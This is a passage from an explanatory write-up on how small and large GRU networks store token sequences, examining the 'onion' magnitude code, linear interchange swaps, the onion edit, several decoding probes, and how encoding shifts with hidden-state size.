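The method would also miss one kind of linear memory in a network of any size. A rotation followed by a swap can separate only slots at right angles to each other. Suppose two slots are single directions 45 degrees apart, each holding one number. A linear readout can recover both numbers, just as two equations determine two unknowns. But any perpendicular component that contains the whole of one slot also contains part of the other, so the swap would corrupt the second number while replacing the first.

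Something like this may have happened in the N = 64 networks without feedback. Csordás and colleagues report that a linear probe decoded 89 per cent of whole strings correctly from these networks' final states, so most of the information was linearly readable. Yet the single-token swap worked only 37 per cent of the time.

Grant and colleagues extended DAS to deal with failures in their own networks. Their version allows any invertible linear map in place of a rotation, so the slots need not be perpendicular. Csordás and colleagues did not try this version on the small networks. If those networks really use an onion code, it would fail too, because the argument from linearity applies whether or not the slots are perpendicular. But the failed swaps alone rule out only perpendicular slots, and only at N = 64, where the control worked.

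If the method could learn any reversible map, not just a linear one, successful swaps would be very weak evidence. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one of its experiments, swaps had the predicted effect 100 per cent of the time in untrained language models with random weights. A non-linear edit can therefore support a hypothesis about the small GRUs only if it is tightly limited, for example to one fixed vector per token and one scale per position.

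## How was a stored token replaced by a magnitude-based edit?

Csordás and colleagues also replaced tokens stored in the small networks using a magnitude-based edit, the onion edit. It has one vector for each token and, within each channel, one scale for each position. It subtracts the old token's vector from the new one's, multiplies the difference by the scale for the token's position and adds the result to the hidden state. The edit succeeded more than 80% of the time on networks where linear swaps almost never worked.

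### The formula

To replace token $i_j$ at position $j$ with a new token $\hat{i}_j$, the edit changes the final state $h_L$ to

$$h' = h_L + s_j \odot \big(E[\hat{i}_j] - E[i_j]\big), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

The table $E$ holds a vector of $N$ numbers for each of the 30 tokens, representing what that token leaves in the GRU's state. These vectors differ from the GRU's input vectors, which pass through the candidate and the update gate before they reach the state, so $E$ has to be learned from scratch.

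The symbols $g$, γ, β and $b$ each stand for $N$ numbers, one per channel. In every channel, the positional scale is the sum of an exponential curve, a straight line and a constant. The exponential is the main part, and the other two let the fitted curve depart from an exact exponential. Because each channel has its own scale, the edit can follow the slight changes of direction that occur when some channels fade faster than others. The toy code is the special case in which every channel has γ = 0.4, $g$ = 2.5 and β = $b$ = 0, which gives scales of 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on.

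Csordás and colleagues took strings from the GRU's training data, picked replacement tokens at random and applied the edit to the final state. The GRU then repeated the string from the edited state. The edit was meant to make the GRU output the new token at position $j$ and leave every other token unchanged.

### One replacement in the toy code

Suppose the memory holds a, b, c, d and the edit should change the second token to c. The scale at position 2 is 0.4, so the edit removes 0.4 of b and adds 0.4 of c:

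| | Amount of a | Amount of b | Amount of c | Amount of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a, b, c, d | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.064 |
| Edit | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Edited memory | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.064 |

The edited memory is the same one the toy model would have built from a, c, c, d. Peeling returns a, then c. Subtracting 0.4 of c leaves 0.16, the amount stored for the c already in position 3, so the model outputs c again and then d.

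The result depends on using the right scale. With the scale for position 1, the edit would leave 1.16 of c and −0.6 of b, and the model would output c, a, a, a. With the scale for position 3, the model would output a, c, b, b, in which the replaced token is correct but the edit has made the two tokens after it wrong.

Smaller errors matter too, because peeling subtracts whole layers and any leftover from the edit stays in the memory until the end. The last token is decoded correctly only if the leftover is smaller than the last layer. In the example, any scale between 0.336 and 0.464 would work. In a nine-token string the last layer is only 0.00066, so an edit to the first token would need a scale accurate to within 0.07 per cent. Real networks may tolerate larger errors, since their scales may shrink more slowly and a GRU may overwrite some of the leftover while it repeats the string. Even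 so, an edit with badly fitted scales could not get many whole strings right.

In the idealised case, the formula can use a single scale per position and ignore the length of the string, even though each later opening of a GRU's update gate shrinks the layers already stored. With the idealised gates for γ = 0.4, the first layer has a scale of 0.616 in a four-token string and 0.600 in a nine-token string. Using the nine-token value on the shorter string leaves an error of 0.016, less than half the scale of that string's last layer, 0.039. The same is true at the other lengths.

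### How often it worked

The onion edit scored 0.83 ± 0.03 at N = 48 and 0.87 ± 0.03 at N = 64, averaged over five networks of each size. Csordás and colleagues also tried it on the padding-only networks, which can't peel and so should have no use for an onion code:

| Decoding | Hidden size | Ordinary strings repeated | Onion edit | Pair swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output feedback | 48 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
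| Output feedback | 64 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Padding tokens only | 48 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Padding tokens only | 64 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

A perfect edit would score about as well as the network does on ordinary strings. With feedback, the onion edit scores 10 to 12 points lower, so it leaves out a small part of how these networks store a token.

In the two rows for N = 64, the onion edit works on the networks with feedback and usually fails on those without, while the pair swap does the reverse. So the onion edit is not flexible enough to fit just any memory of 64 numbers. Csordás and colleagues attribute its failures on the padding-only networks to the shape of its formula, which cannot match every pattern in which gates might close.

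But the edit still scored 0.41, well above zero, on networks that are very unlikely to use an onion code. It also works on the largest networks, which have separate slots. So a high score alone does not show that a network uses an onion code. At N = 64, the evidence for an onion code is the high score together with the failure of the linear swaps.

### What the control removed

As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1 in every channel. Accuracy fell to 21 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the full edit at N = 64. This removed only 128 of the edit's 2,176 learned numbers.

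It is easy to take this for a test of what happens when the edit ignores position, but it isn't one. With both parameters at 1, the scale becomes

$$s_j = (g + b) + j$$

The scale still changes by 1 at each position, but this fixed slope does not limit the control much, because the token vectors can grow or shrink. If $g + b$ is −10, for example, the scales run from −9 to −1, and reversing the signs of the token vectors gives a magnitude that falls steadily from 9 to 1. By adjusting $E$ and $g + b$ together, the control can produce any straight line except a perfectly flat one, which it can approximate very closely.

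In each channel, the control's scale follows a straight line across positions. A straight line crosses an exponential curve at most twice, so the control can match an exponential scale exactly at no more than two of the nine positions. A line through the toy code's first two scales, 1 and 0.4, reaches −0.2 at position 3, where the correct scale is 0.16, so the edit would push the third token in the wrong direction.

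The drop from 87 to 21 per cent is evidence that the scales in the small networks follow a curve rather than a straight line. It is weaker evidence that the curve is exactly exponential, because the other two terms in the full formula can also produce a curve. Some of the drop may come from training, if a slope of 1 in every channel makes good values harder to find.

An edit with no information about position would need γ = 1 and β = 0, so that the scale is the same at every position. Csordás and colleagues do not report testing such an edit. The test would have shown directly how much of the original edit's success depends on magnitude.

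### Did the edit have an easier job than the swaps?

The onion edit and DAS are about equally flexible, measured by how many numbers each learns, so the difference in scores is not due to the onion edit having many more adjustable numbers. At N = 64, the onion edit learns 30 × 64 = 1,920 numbers for the token vectors and 4 × 64 = 256 for the scales, or 2,176 in total. DAS learns 2,656, counting the free angles of its rotation and its assignment scores. At N = 48, the totals are 1,632 for the onion edit and 1,608 for DAS. Neither method has nearly enough numbers to memorise a million training strings.

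The onion edit changes one token, while the single-token swap replaces about half the positions in a string at once. This difference exaggerates the gap between their scores (0.87 and 0.00) but can't account for it. If separate onion edits failed independently, four in a row would still succeed more than half the time (0.87⁴ ≈ 0.57). The pair swap also changes only one token, yet it scored 0.01.

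The onion edit also has the advantage of starting with more information than a linear swap. It receives the old token, the new token and the position, so it needs only each token's representation in the state. A linear swap receives only the positions, so it has to find the tokens in the two hidden states and separate them from everything else. Because the onion edit never reads anything from the memory, its success is evidence about how the network writes a token, and other experiments have to show that the token can be read back.

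Comparing the onion edit with a looser one, which Csordás and colleagues did not try, clarifies how much the onion edit shows about writing. The looser edit would have a separate vector for every token at every position. It would need 270 vectors, or 17,280 numbers at N = 64, and would work on any memory that is a sum of one fixed contribution per token. Both a memory with slots and an onion can have that form. The onion edit needs only about an eighth as many numbers because it builds all nine vectors for a token from a single one. This works only if a token's contributions at different positions are close to rescaled copies of each other, channel by channel.

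### The same edit as a swap of features

Csordás and colleagues show that the onion edit is equivalent to an interchange intervention when the features are defined non-linearly, even though the edit uses no second string.

They start with a probe trained to read the string from the final state by peeling. Let $\mathcal{P}(h)_j$ be the token that the probe finds at position $j$. The feature map $\mathcal{F}$ then turns the state into a list containing the vector of each predicted token and a remainder:

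$$\mathcal{F}(h) = \big\langle E[\mathcal{P}(h)_1],\; \dots,\; E[\mathcal{P}(h)_L],\; r \big\rangle, \qquad r = h - \sum_{j=1}^{L} s_j \odot E[\mathcal{P}(h)_j]$$

The inverse map scales the token vectors again and adds everything up:

$$\mathcal{F}^{-1}(f_1, \dots, f_L, r) = r + \sum_{j=1}^{L} s_j \odot f_j$$

Only the reading step is non-linear, because the probe has to select one whole token at a time and each selection depends on what it has already subtracted.

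In the paper as printed, the sum in the remainder starts at position 2 and the sum in the inverse starts at position 1, so the two formulas don't undo each other. For the string a, b in the toy code, the remainder would still contain the first layer, and the inverse would add it again, giving 2 of a and 0.4 of b. Starting both sums at 2 would make them consistent, but swapping the first token's feature would then have no effect on the state. Both sums must start at 1, which also fits the paper's proof and its description of the remainder.

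Csordás and colleagues add that rebuilding the state involves some loss, because the probe is only 98 per cent accurate. With the corrected formula, there is no loss, however inaccurate the probe is. If the probe predicts the wrong token, the map subtracts the wrong vector to get the remainder, and the inverse restores the state by adding the same vector back.

If an experimenter swaps a feature that has been misread, the swap removes a token that was not there and leaves the real one in place. The feature map relies on the theory of causal abstraction developed by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, which covers translations that are reversible in both directions. Converting a state to features and back must return the original state, and the same must hold for features converted to a state and back.

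The second condition can fail even when the probe reads every original string correctly. For example, in the toy code with γ = 0.6, peeling reads the string a, c, b, b without error. Replacing c with b gives the memory of a, b, b, b, which peeling misreads, so changing one feature has altered how others are read. This cannot happen in the toy code when γ is below one half, and every token can then be changed separately.

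Now take a base string $p_1, \dots, p_L$ and a source string with token $q_j$ at position $j$, and suppose that the probe reads both correctly. Swapping the feature at position $j$ and applying the inverse gives

$$\hat{h} = r^b + \sum_{k \neq j} s_k \odot E[p_k] + s_j \odot E[q_j]$$

Here $r^b$ is the remainder of the base state $h^b$. By definition, the base state is equal to $r^b$ plus all the scaled vectors of its own tokens. The new state differs from it only at position $j$, so

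$$\hat{h} = h^b + s_j \odot \big(E[q_j] - E[p_j]\big)$$

This is the onion edit. In the two-token example where every rotation failed, the base was a, b and the source was b, c. The probe decodes b from the source memory, subtracts it, and then decodes c. Replacing b's vector with c's in the base memory gives 1 times a's vector plus 0.4 times c's, which is the memory of the target a, c.

The source state $h^s$ does not appear in the last formula. It only determines which of the 30 tokens the probe uses, so any source with the same token at position $j$ gives exactly the same edit. Csordás and colleagues could therefore leave out source strings.

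A linear swap copies its new values from the source state, so they include any effects that the source's other tokens had on that part of the state. If a GRU stores d slightly differently after a than after c, the swap copies that difference too. The onion edit always inserts the same d, scaled for its position, so it leaves out these small differences, which may explain some of the strings on which it fails.

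## Can the stored sequence be read all at once?

The onion edit changes the memory without reading it. To study how it can be read, Csordás and colleagues froze the trained networks and trained five kinds of probe to recover the whole string from the final state $h_L$. On the small networks with output feedback, the probes that predicted all the tokens at once failed almost completely. The successful probes found one token at a time and used each one to find the next.

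### Five probes

The linear probe multiplies the state by a matrix to get a score for each of the 30 tokens at each of the nine positions, or 270 scores in all. It then picks the highest-scoring token at each position. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) does the same, but with non-linear units between the state and the scores. The paper doesn't say how many layers the MLP has or how wide they are, and both affect what we can conclude from its failure.

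Two more probes are GRUs that start from the frozen state and output one token per step. The GRU probe with feedback receives each token it outputs as its next input, as the original network does. Csordás and colleagues included it to check that a new decoder can easily learn to read a fixed state. The GRU probe without feedback receives no tokens, so it must track its place in the string using only its state.

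The onion probe has peeling built in. It starts from $\tilde h_0 = h_L$ and does the following for each position $j$:

$$\hat{\imath}_j = \arg\max C(\tilde h_{j-1}), \qquad \tilde h_j = \tilde h_{j-1} - s_j \odot E[\hat{\imath}_j]$$

The classifier $C$ identifies the token with the largest layer. The probe then subtracts that token's vector at the scale $s_j$ for position $j$, which has the same form as in the onion edit. The classifier is itself a small MLP with two layers of weights:

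$$C(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \max(0,\, \mathrm{LN}(W_1 h + b_1)) + b_2\big)$$

LN stands for layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a set of numbers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Csordás and colleagues say that the probe does not strictly need this step but learns much faster with it. A likely reason is that the later layers are very small, and normalisation can enlarge what remains after each subtraction. In the toy code, the ninth layer is about 1,500 times smaller than the first.

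### What the probes recovered

The table gives the share of strings that each probe recovered in full, averaged over five networks of each kind. The last row shows how well the networks themselves repeat strings.

| Probe | With feedback, N = 48 | With feedback, N = 64 | Padding only, N = 48 | Padding only, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.31 ± 0.10 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
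| MLP | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.00 | 0.53 ± 0.25 | 0.95 ± 0.04 |
| GRU without feedback | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| GRU with feedback | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.00 | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Onion | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
| The network itself | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 0.88 ± 0.11 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

The paper's main text gives the onion probe's accuracy as 98 per cent, but its full results list 97 per cent for that probe at N = 64 and 98 per cent for the GRU probe with feedback. The difference doesn't affect the conclusions.

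The failed swaps could only have found slots at right angles to each other. A linear probe can separate slots at any angle as long as they do not overlap, and it could also read pairs of adjacent tokens if each pair had its own subspace. The probe scored 0.01 on the networks with feedback. At N = 64 it recovered 89 per cent of strings from the padding-only networks, so it can learn to read a state of this size. The low score is therefore good evidence that the N = 64 networks with feedback have no linear slots of either kind, or only slots so nearly parallel that the probe could not tell them apart. The comparison is weaker at N = 48, where the probe recovered only 31 per cent of strings from the padding-only networks.

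The linear probe could have recovered many individual tokens and still scored 0.01, because one mistake is enough to fail a string and nearly all test strings have between four and nine tokens. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every position, a probe that got 43 per cent of tokens right would recover about 1 per cent of strings, and one that got 80 per cent right would recover about a quarter.

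Csordás and colleagues do not report accuracy at each position, which would be more informative. If the networks use an onion code, a linear probe should read the first token well and the later ones badly. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* does give results by position for its word-repeating network, where the onion method works over the first few positions and degrades sharply from the fourth.

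### Why later tokens are hard to read directly

The earlier proof that no linear map can isolate one layer of an onion does not settle what a linear probe can do, because a probe only has to give the correct token the highest score.

The toy code shows why even this is too much for a linear probe. Take the four strings of two tokens made from a and b, with scales of 1 and 0.4, and arrange them by how much more a than b the memory contains:

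| String | Amount of a minus amount of b | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, b | −1.4 | b | b |
| b, a | −0.6 | b | a |
| a, b | 0.6 | a | b |
| a, a | 1.4 | a | a |

All four memories lie on a straight line, because the amounts of a and b always add up to 1.4. Along this line, the difference between a linear probe's scores for a and b rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same, so its output can switch between a and b at most once. A linear probe can therefore read the first token, which switches once from b to a. The second token switches three times, so a linear probe must get at least one of the four strings wrong. The same is true for any second scale between 0 and 1.

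An MLP can follow several switches, but the number of switches roughly doubles with each position. The ninth token switches 511 times along the line of all nine-token strings made from a and b. If the MLP has a single hidden layer and uses the same kind of unit as the onion probe's classifier, each unit can add only one bend to the preference, so the MLP would need at least 510 units to read all these strings correctly. A narrow or shallow MLP could therefore fail to read information that a larger one could recover. This example doesn't limit the MLP's test score, however, because random strings from 30 symbols almost never contain only two of them.

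Peeling avoids the doubling. After the probe subtracts the first token at a scale of 1, the strings "b, b" and "a, b" both leave −0.4 in the table's second column, and "b, a" and "a, a" both leave 0.4. The second token is then as easy to read as the first was. The probe can repeat this for each layer, using nine small steps instead of one very complicated function.

### Is decoding without feedback impossible?

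Csordás and colleagues conclude that once a network has learned an onion code, a decoder without feedback cannot read it. Their best evidence is that, at N = 64, the GRU probe with feedback recovers 98 per cent of strings and the one without recovers 25 per cent. The probe without feedback does recover 98 per cent of strings from the padding-only networks of the same size, so its low score is specific to the memories of networks that had feedback during training.

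Reading the stored sequence all at once is difficult, but the onion probe shows that it is possible. The probe's only input is the final state $h_L$, and its subtractions use guesses it computes from that state. Unrolling its loop nine times gives a deep network with fixed weights that takes in $h_L$ and returns the whole string in one pass. This network is non-linear and reuses the same classifier at every stage. At N = 64, it is right 97 per cent of the time.

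The written-out network can fairly be described as still having internal feedback. A more accurate claim is therefore that reading an onion code seems to take a series of steps, each of which depends on the token found in the step before. In principle, it doesn't matter whether that token leaves the decoder and comes back as an input.

Feedback makes a large practical difference to a GRU. Without it, the GRU would have to use its state to identify the token it has just output and remove that token's vector in a single update. An update is a shallow computation, and the 64 channels that would perform it also hold the rest of the string. Even so, the GRU probe recovers a quarter of the strings, as many as it would recover if it read every four-token string and half of the five-token ones.

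The probes' scores also depend on how well they were trained. The padding-only networks provide a check, because their own decoder is a GRU without feedback. At N = 48 this decoder repeats 88 per cent of strings correctly on average, but the GRU probe without feedback recovers only 77 per cent from the same kind of state. In at least some of the networks, then, the probe's training missed a better solution. This shortfall is too small to explain the gap between 98 and 25 per cent, but it is a reason to treat every probe's score as a minimum.

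### When a successful probe is weak evidence

The onion probe also recovers 96 per cent of strings from the padding-only networks at N = 64, where a linear probe does nearly as well and the onion edit usually fails. The onion probe's success therefore does not show that a network uses an onion code.

The probe can succeed on other kinds of memory because its subtractions need not remove layers. If the vectors in $E$ share a common part, every subtraction moves the state in a predictable direction, whichever token the probe has just found. The classifier could use the total movement to count the tokens already read, and then read the next slot. This would not work for the edit, because the network's original decoder has to read the result.

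Sutter and colleagues describe a related problem with learned maps between networks and algorithms. In one experiment, their non-linear maps scored almost perfectly throughout a network's training, while linear maps followed the network's own performance more closely. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network, which suggests that a map can learn part of the task itself. On the repeat task, a probe can only get a random string from the network's state, so a high score shows that the state contains the string, but not that the network reads it in the same way as the probe. Csordás and colleagues do not report running their probes on untrained GRUs, which would have shown how much a probe can recover from a state that training has not organised.

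The evidence for an onion code at N = 64 is therefore three results taken together. The state contains nearly every string, a linear probe can recover almost none of them, and a decoder that removes each token before decoding the next can recover almost all of them.

### Sixty-four channels do not force an onion code

Csordás and colleagues explain the onion code as a way of saving space, because it needs only 30 directions instead of a separate one for every token at every position.

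The padding-only networks show that this saving is not necessary at N = 64, since they solve the task and most of what they store is linearly readable. A state of 64 numbers can therefore hold nine tokens in a largely linear form that a GRU can learn to write and read.

The two kinds of network differ only in whether they receive feedback during decoding, so feedback must be what leads training to the onion code at this size. Feedback supplies the exact token that peeling has to remove, so the network doesn't have to work out internally what it has just output, and can leave the later tokens obscured by the earlier ones. Decoding with feedback does not require an onion code, however. The GRU probe with feedback recovers every string from the padding-only networks at N = 64, and the largest networks trained with feedback use slots.

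Saving space may matter more at N = 48, where the padding-only networks do worse on average, though their scores vary too much between runs to be sure.

Csordás and colleagues also say that padding-only networks cannot learn an onion code at any size. The probes do not test this directly, since they show that a GRU without feedback has trouble learning to read an onion code that another network has already fixed. A padding-only network uses the same weights to write and read, so training could adjust the two together. The results at N = 64 suggest that such networks learn something else, but not that they could never learn an onion code.

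### Which tokens can a network reach?

Peeling reaches tokens only from largest to smallest magnitude, so Csordás and colleagues regard the code as suited to repeating a sequence forwards or backwards, but not to retrieving an arbitrary item. Repeating backwards might be easier for a GRU than repeating forwards, since constant update gates already give the last token the largest layer. But the researchers trained their networks only to repeat strings forwards.

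An external probe such as the onion probe can look up the token at any position, say the fifth, because it can work on a copy of the state and output only that token. A GRU has no spare copy, so peeling off the first four tokens to reach the fifth erases them from its state. It would have to add them back before it could output the second.

The limit applies to reading but not to editing. The onion edit can replace the seventh token without changing the six layers above it, because the scale for position 7 is fixed in advance. But the edit requires the old token as an input, and a network with only the state would have to peel off six layers to recover it.

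## How does hidden-state size change the encoding?

With output feedback, networks of 64 channels learn an onion code and networks of 1,024 channels learn slots. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks of 128, 256 and 512 channels on the same task with the same settings. The table gives the mean score over five networks at each size, all with feedback:

| Test | N = 48 | N = 64 | N = 128 | N = 256 | N = 512 | N = 1,024 |
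|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token swap | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 0.91 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Pair swap | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.54 ± 0.05 | 0.97 ± 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Onion edit | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.89 ± 0.04 | 0.91 ± 0.08 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.31 ± 0.03 | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
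| MLP probe | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

### Where the change happens

The single-token swap almost never works at sizes up to N = 128. It works on fewer than one string in five at N = 256 and on nearly all strings from N = 512. In their results section, Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks with N of at least 512 have a separate subspace for each position. But the introduction lists 128, 512 and 1,024 as the sizes with position-specific subspaces, and a later passage includes every size from 256 upwards. The score of 0.01 at N = 128 does not support including that size in the introduction's list. The later passage is defensible only if subspaces for pairs also count.

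These differences matter because readers tend to cite the result without giving the hidden size. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list the GRU among the counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis but don't give its hidden size. Yet they also argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a specific model, location in the model, feature and dataset. By that standard, "GRUs use onion codes" is not specific enough, because whether this is true changes between N = 64 and N = 512 with the rest of the set-up fixed.

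The pair swap starts to work at smaller sizes than the single-token swap. It succeeds on about half the strings at N = 128 and on nearly all of them at N = 256.

The onion edit's row rises by only about 0.1 from the smallest size to the largest, while every other row rises from roughly 0 to roughly 1. On its own, this row would suggest that networks of all sizes use the same code.

The linear probe is scored on whole strings, which makes the change look more abrupt than it is. If errors are independent and equally likely at every position, the probe decodes about 43 per cent of individual tokens correctly at N = 64, 83 per cent at N = 128 and 98 per cent at N = 256.

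The MLP probe's result is within 0.03 of the pair swap's at every size. At N = 128, the MLP probe still misses nearly half the strings, while the onion probe recovers all of them. So the state contains the strings, but many are in a form that the MLP could not decode in a single pass.

The five networks with N = 128 score an average of 0.54 on the pair swap, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The spread is so small that the swap must partly work on each network's memory. If some networks used pairs and scored near 1 while others used onion representations and scored near 0, the standard deviation would be about 0.5.

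### Sharp gates at N = 1,024

The update gates of a network with N = 1,024 all start open. Individual gates then close sharply at different positions and stay closed. Csordás and colleagues find similar patterns across all 1,024 channels and report that the pattern is the same for every input. So the gates depend almost entirely on how many tokens the network has read, rather than on which tokens they were.

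If a channel's update gate is 1 up to and including step $k$ and 0 afterwards, the channel ends up with only the content of step $k$.

The channels that close at the same step form the slot for that position. If the nine positions share the channels equally, each slot has about 114. Csordás and colleagues do not report how many dimensions their search assigned to each position.

When a four-token string ends, the channels for positions 5 to 9 are still open. In the idealised pattern, these channels all hold the fourth token until the marker that starts the repeat phase overwrites them. The spare copies would do no harm, and the marker's location could even record the string's length.

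The search could find a swap that works by accident, and it has far more chances to do so in a larger state, because the rotation has 2,016 free angles at N = 64 and 523,776 at N = 1,024. Csordás and colleagues do not report running the search on untrained GRUs as a control. But the gate plot is independent evidence for slots, because plotting the gates requires no fitting. It also shows slots made of whole channels, which are at right angles to one another by construction.

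### Pairs, or slots that overlap

At N = 256, the pair swap scores 0.97 and the single-token swap scores 0.18. Csordás and colleagues take this as evidence that medium-sized networks store pairs of adjacent tokens, which is their second hypothesis.

The linear probe recovers 89 per cent of whole strings at N = 256, which complicates this reading. If a network stored each pair as a unit, with an unrelated vector for each of the 900 possible pairs, the probe would have little chance of recovering single tokens from the roughly 30 dimensions available per pair. Individual tokens are therefore linearly readable from whatever these networks store.

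Gates that close over two steps instead of one would produce this combination of results. Suppose a channel's gate is 1 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2 and 0 afterwards. The channel ends up with half of the first token and half of the second. A memory for three tokens could then have three groups of channels:

| Group of channels | Content |
|---|---|
| First | Half of token 1, half of token 2 |
| Second | Half of token 2, half of token 3 |
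| Third | All of token 3 |

A linear readout can recover every token. It reads token 3 from the third group, gets token 2 by doubling the second group and subtracting token 3, and gets token 1 in the same way from the first group. But a single-token swap fails because the first two groups, which it would have to copy from the source to replace token 2, also contain the source's tokens 1 and 3. The pair swap copies the same groups and works because its source has the correct neighbouring tokens.

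In this example, token 2 lies partly in the first group and partly in the second, and token 1 lies only in the first. In a longer string, the vectors for the same token at adjacent middle positions would be 60 degrees apart, compared with 0 in a pure onion code and 90 with separate slots. The three codes may therefore be points on a continuous scale, determined by how quickly each channel closes. At N = 128 the gates might close over three or four steps, which would mix three or four tokens in a channel and cause many pair swaps to fail too.

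This is a conjecture, because Csordás and colleagues show gates only for N = 64 and N = 1,024. Measuring the angle at every size would test it. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* similarly proposes measuring whether the angle between positions grows towards 90 degrees with capacity, but its network has only one hidden size.

### Counting directions

Csordás and colleagues attribute the small networks' use of an onion code to its needing only 30 distinguishable directions, compared with 270 for a memory with slots.

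Any difficulty would lie in keeping the directions far enough apart for the output layer to pick the right one. The amount of information is not the constraint, since a nine-token string carries only about 44 bits.

If all 270 directions had to be perpendicular, the state would need at least 270 dimensions. N = 512 is the smallest size in the study with that many, and also the smallest at which the single-token swap works on most strings. This fits the explanation well but may be a coincidence, because the directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular.

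For random vectors, *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) derives how much room near-perpendicular directions save. When a state of $N$ numbers holds $M$ items, the correct item's score stands out from the noise by a factor of

$$s = \sqrt{N/M}$$

For nine tokens, $s$ is 2.3 at N = 48, 2.7 at N = 64, 3.8 at N = 128 and 5.3 at N = 256. If the noise follows a normal distribution and 29 wrong tokens compete with the right one, a direct lookup would return the right token about 60, 72, 94 and 99.8 per cent of the time at these four sizes. So direct lookup with 270 random directions works fairly well in 128 dimensions and almost perfectly in 256.

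The same work gives an upper limit of 0.39 bits per neuron for nearly error-free recall with random vectors. At that rate, storing 44 bits takes about 113 neurons. This falls between N = 64 and N = 128, the range where the networks with feedback begin to show some linear structure.

But training can find better vectors than random ones. Five channels are enough for one slot. If each token has 1 or −1 in two of the five channels and 0 in the other three, there are 40 possible vectors, more than the 30 needed. A token scores 2 against its own vector and at most 1 against any other, so the right one always leads by at least half its score. Nine slots use 45 of the smallest network's 48 channels, leaving three for counting.

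Even the smallest networks, then, have enough channels to store tokens in slots, but they may not have enough to use those slots. The output layer reads the same directions at every step, so a network with slots has to move the contents of each slot into those directions in turn. With tokens already filling 45 of its 48 channels, the network has little space to do this. An onion code avoids the problem because every layer already lies along the directions that the output layer reads, and the network only has to remove the top layer.

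### Slots fit in 128 channels

The padding-only networks, which receive no feedback, show how small a state a trained GRU can fill with slots:

| Test on padding-only networks | N = 48 | N = 64 | N = 128 | N = 256 | N = 512 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token swap | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion edit | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

At N = 128, the single-token swap works on almost every string. These networks store nine tokens in nine perpendicular slots, using fewer than half of the 270 dimensions needed by a strict count. Networks of the same size with feedback score 0.01 on the same test.

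Csordás and colleagues suggest that a network puts each token in its own subspace when the state has enough space relative to the task. The comparison at N = 128 suggests that space isn't the whole explanation, because networks with feedback don't use slots at this size even though the state has enough space for them. The single-token swap first passes 0.9 at N = 512 with feedback, compared with N = 128 without it.

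Hidden-state size still clearly matters, because the encoding changes with size in the first table even though feedback is present at every size. But a larger hidden state has more weights as well as more available directions, and the extra weights give the network more capacity to move tokens around during the repeat phase. The experiments can't separate these two effects, because every run used 30 symbols and strings of up to nine tokens. Training networks with N = 64 on an alphabet of 10 symbols would help, because it would reduce the number of directions needed from 270 to 90 while keeping nine slots to read in turn. If the number of directions is what matters, some linear structure should appear.

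### Why the onion edit works on large networks

The onion edit scores 0.94 at N = 1,024, on networks whose gates and swap scores both suggest that they use slots. Csordás and colleagues call this surprising. They attribute it to all the networks starting with open gates and closing them in order as the string goes on, which lets a formula with smoothly changing scales approximate the real gating pattern. The formula cannot produce a sharp change in one channel, but it can compensate by combining many channels with different decay rates.

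One slot shows how such a combination could succeed. A channel in the slot for position 5 depends only on the fifth token, so its correct scale is 1 at position 5 and 0 at every other position. When γ is positive, an exponential plus a straight line bends in only one direction and crosses zero at most twice. The edit must therefore be wrong in that channel for most positions, either missing the fifth token or disturbing the slot when it edits another token.

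The errors can cancel, though, because the decoder adds up evidence from many channels. A weighted sum of nine exponentials with different values of γ can match any nine numbers exactly, including a single 1 surrounded by zeros. The edit learns a separate entry in each channel for every token's vector, and these entries can act as the weights. This takes about nine channels for each number the decoder reads from the slot. A slot has about seven channels at N = 64, 14 at N = 128, and 114 at N = 1,024.

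The onion edit's scores on the padding-only networks fit this account, rising from 0.41 at N = 64 to 0.98 at N = 1,024. From N = 128 upwards, single-token swaps work perfectly, which shows that these networks have slots. The onion edit therefore approximates slots more closely as the number of channels grows.

The edit also becomes less informative as N grows. At N = 64, it scores 0.46 higher on networks with feedback than on those without. The gap falls to 0.13 at N = 128, and from N = 256 the edit does as well or slightly better on networks without feedback. At these larger sizes, a score of 0.9 would be expected from either an onion code or slots.

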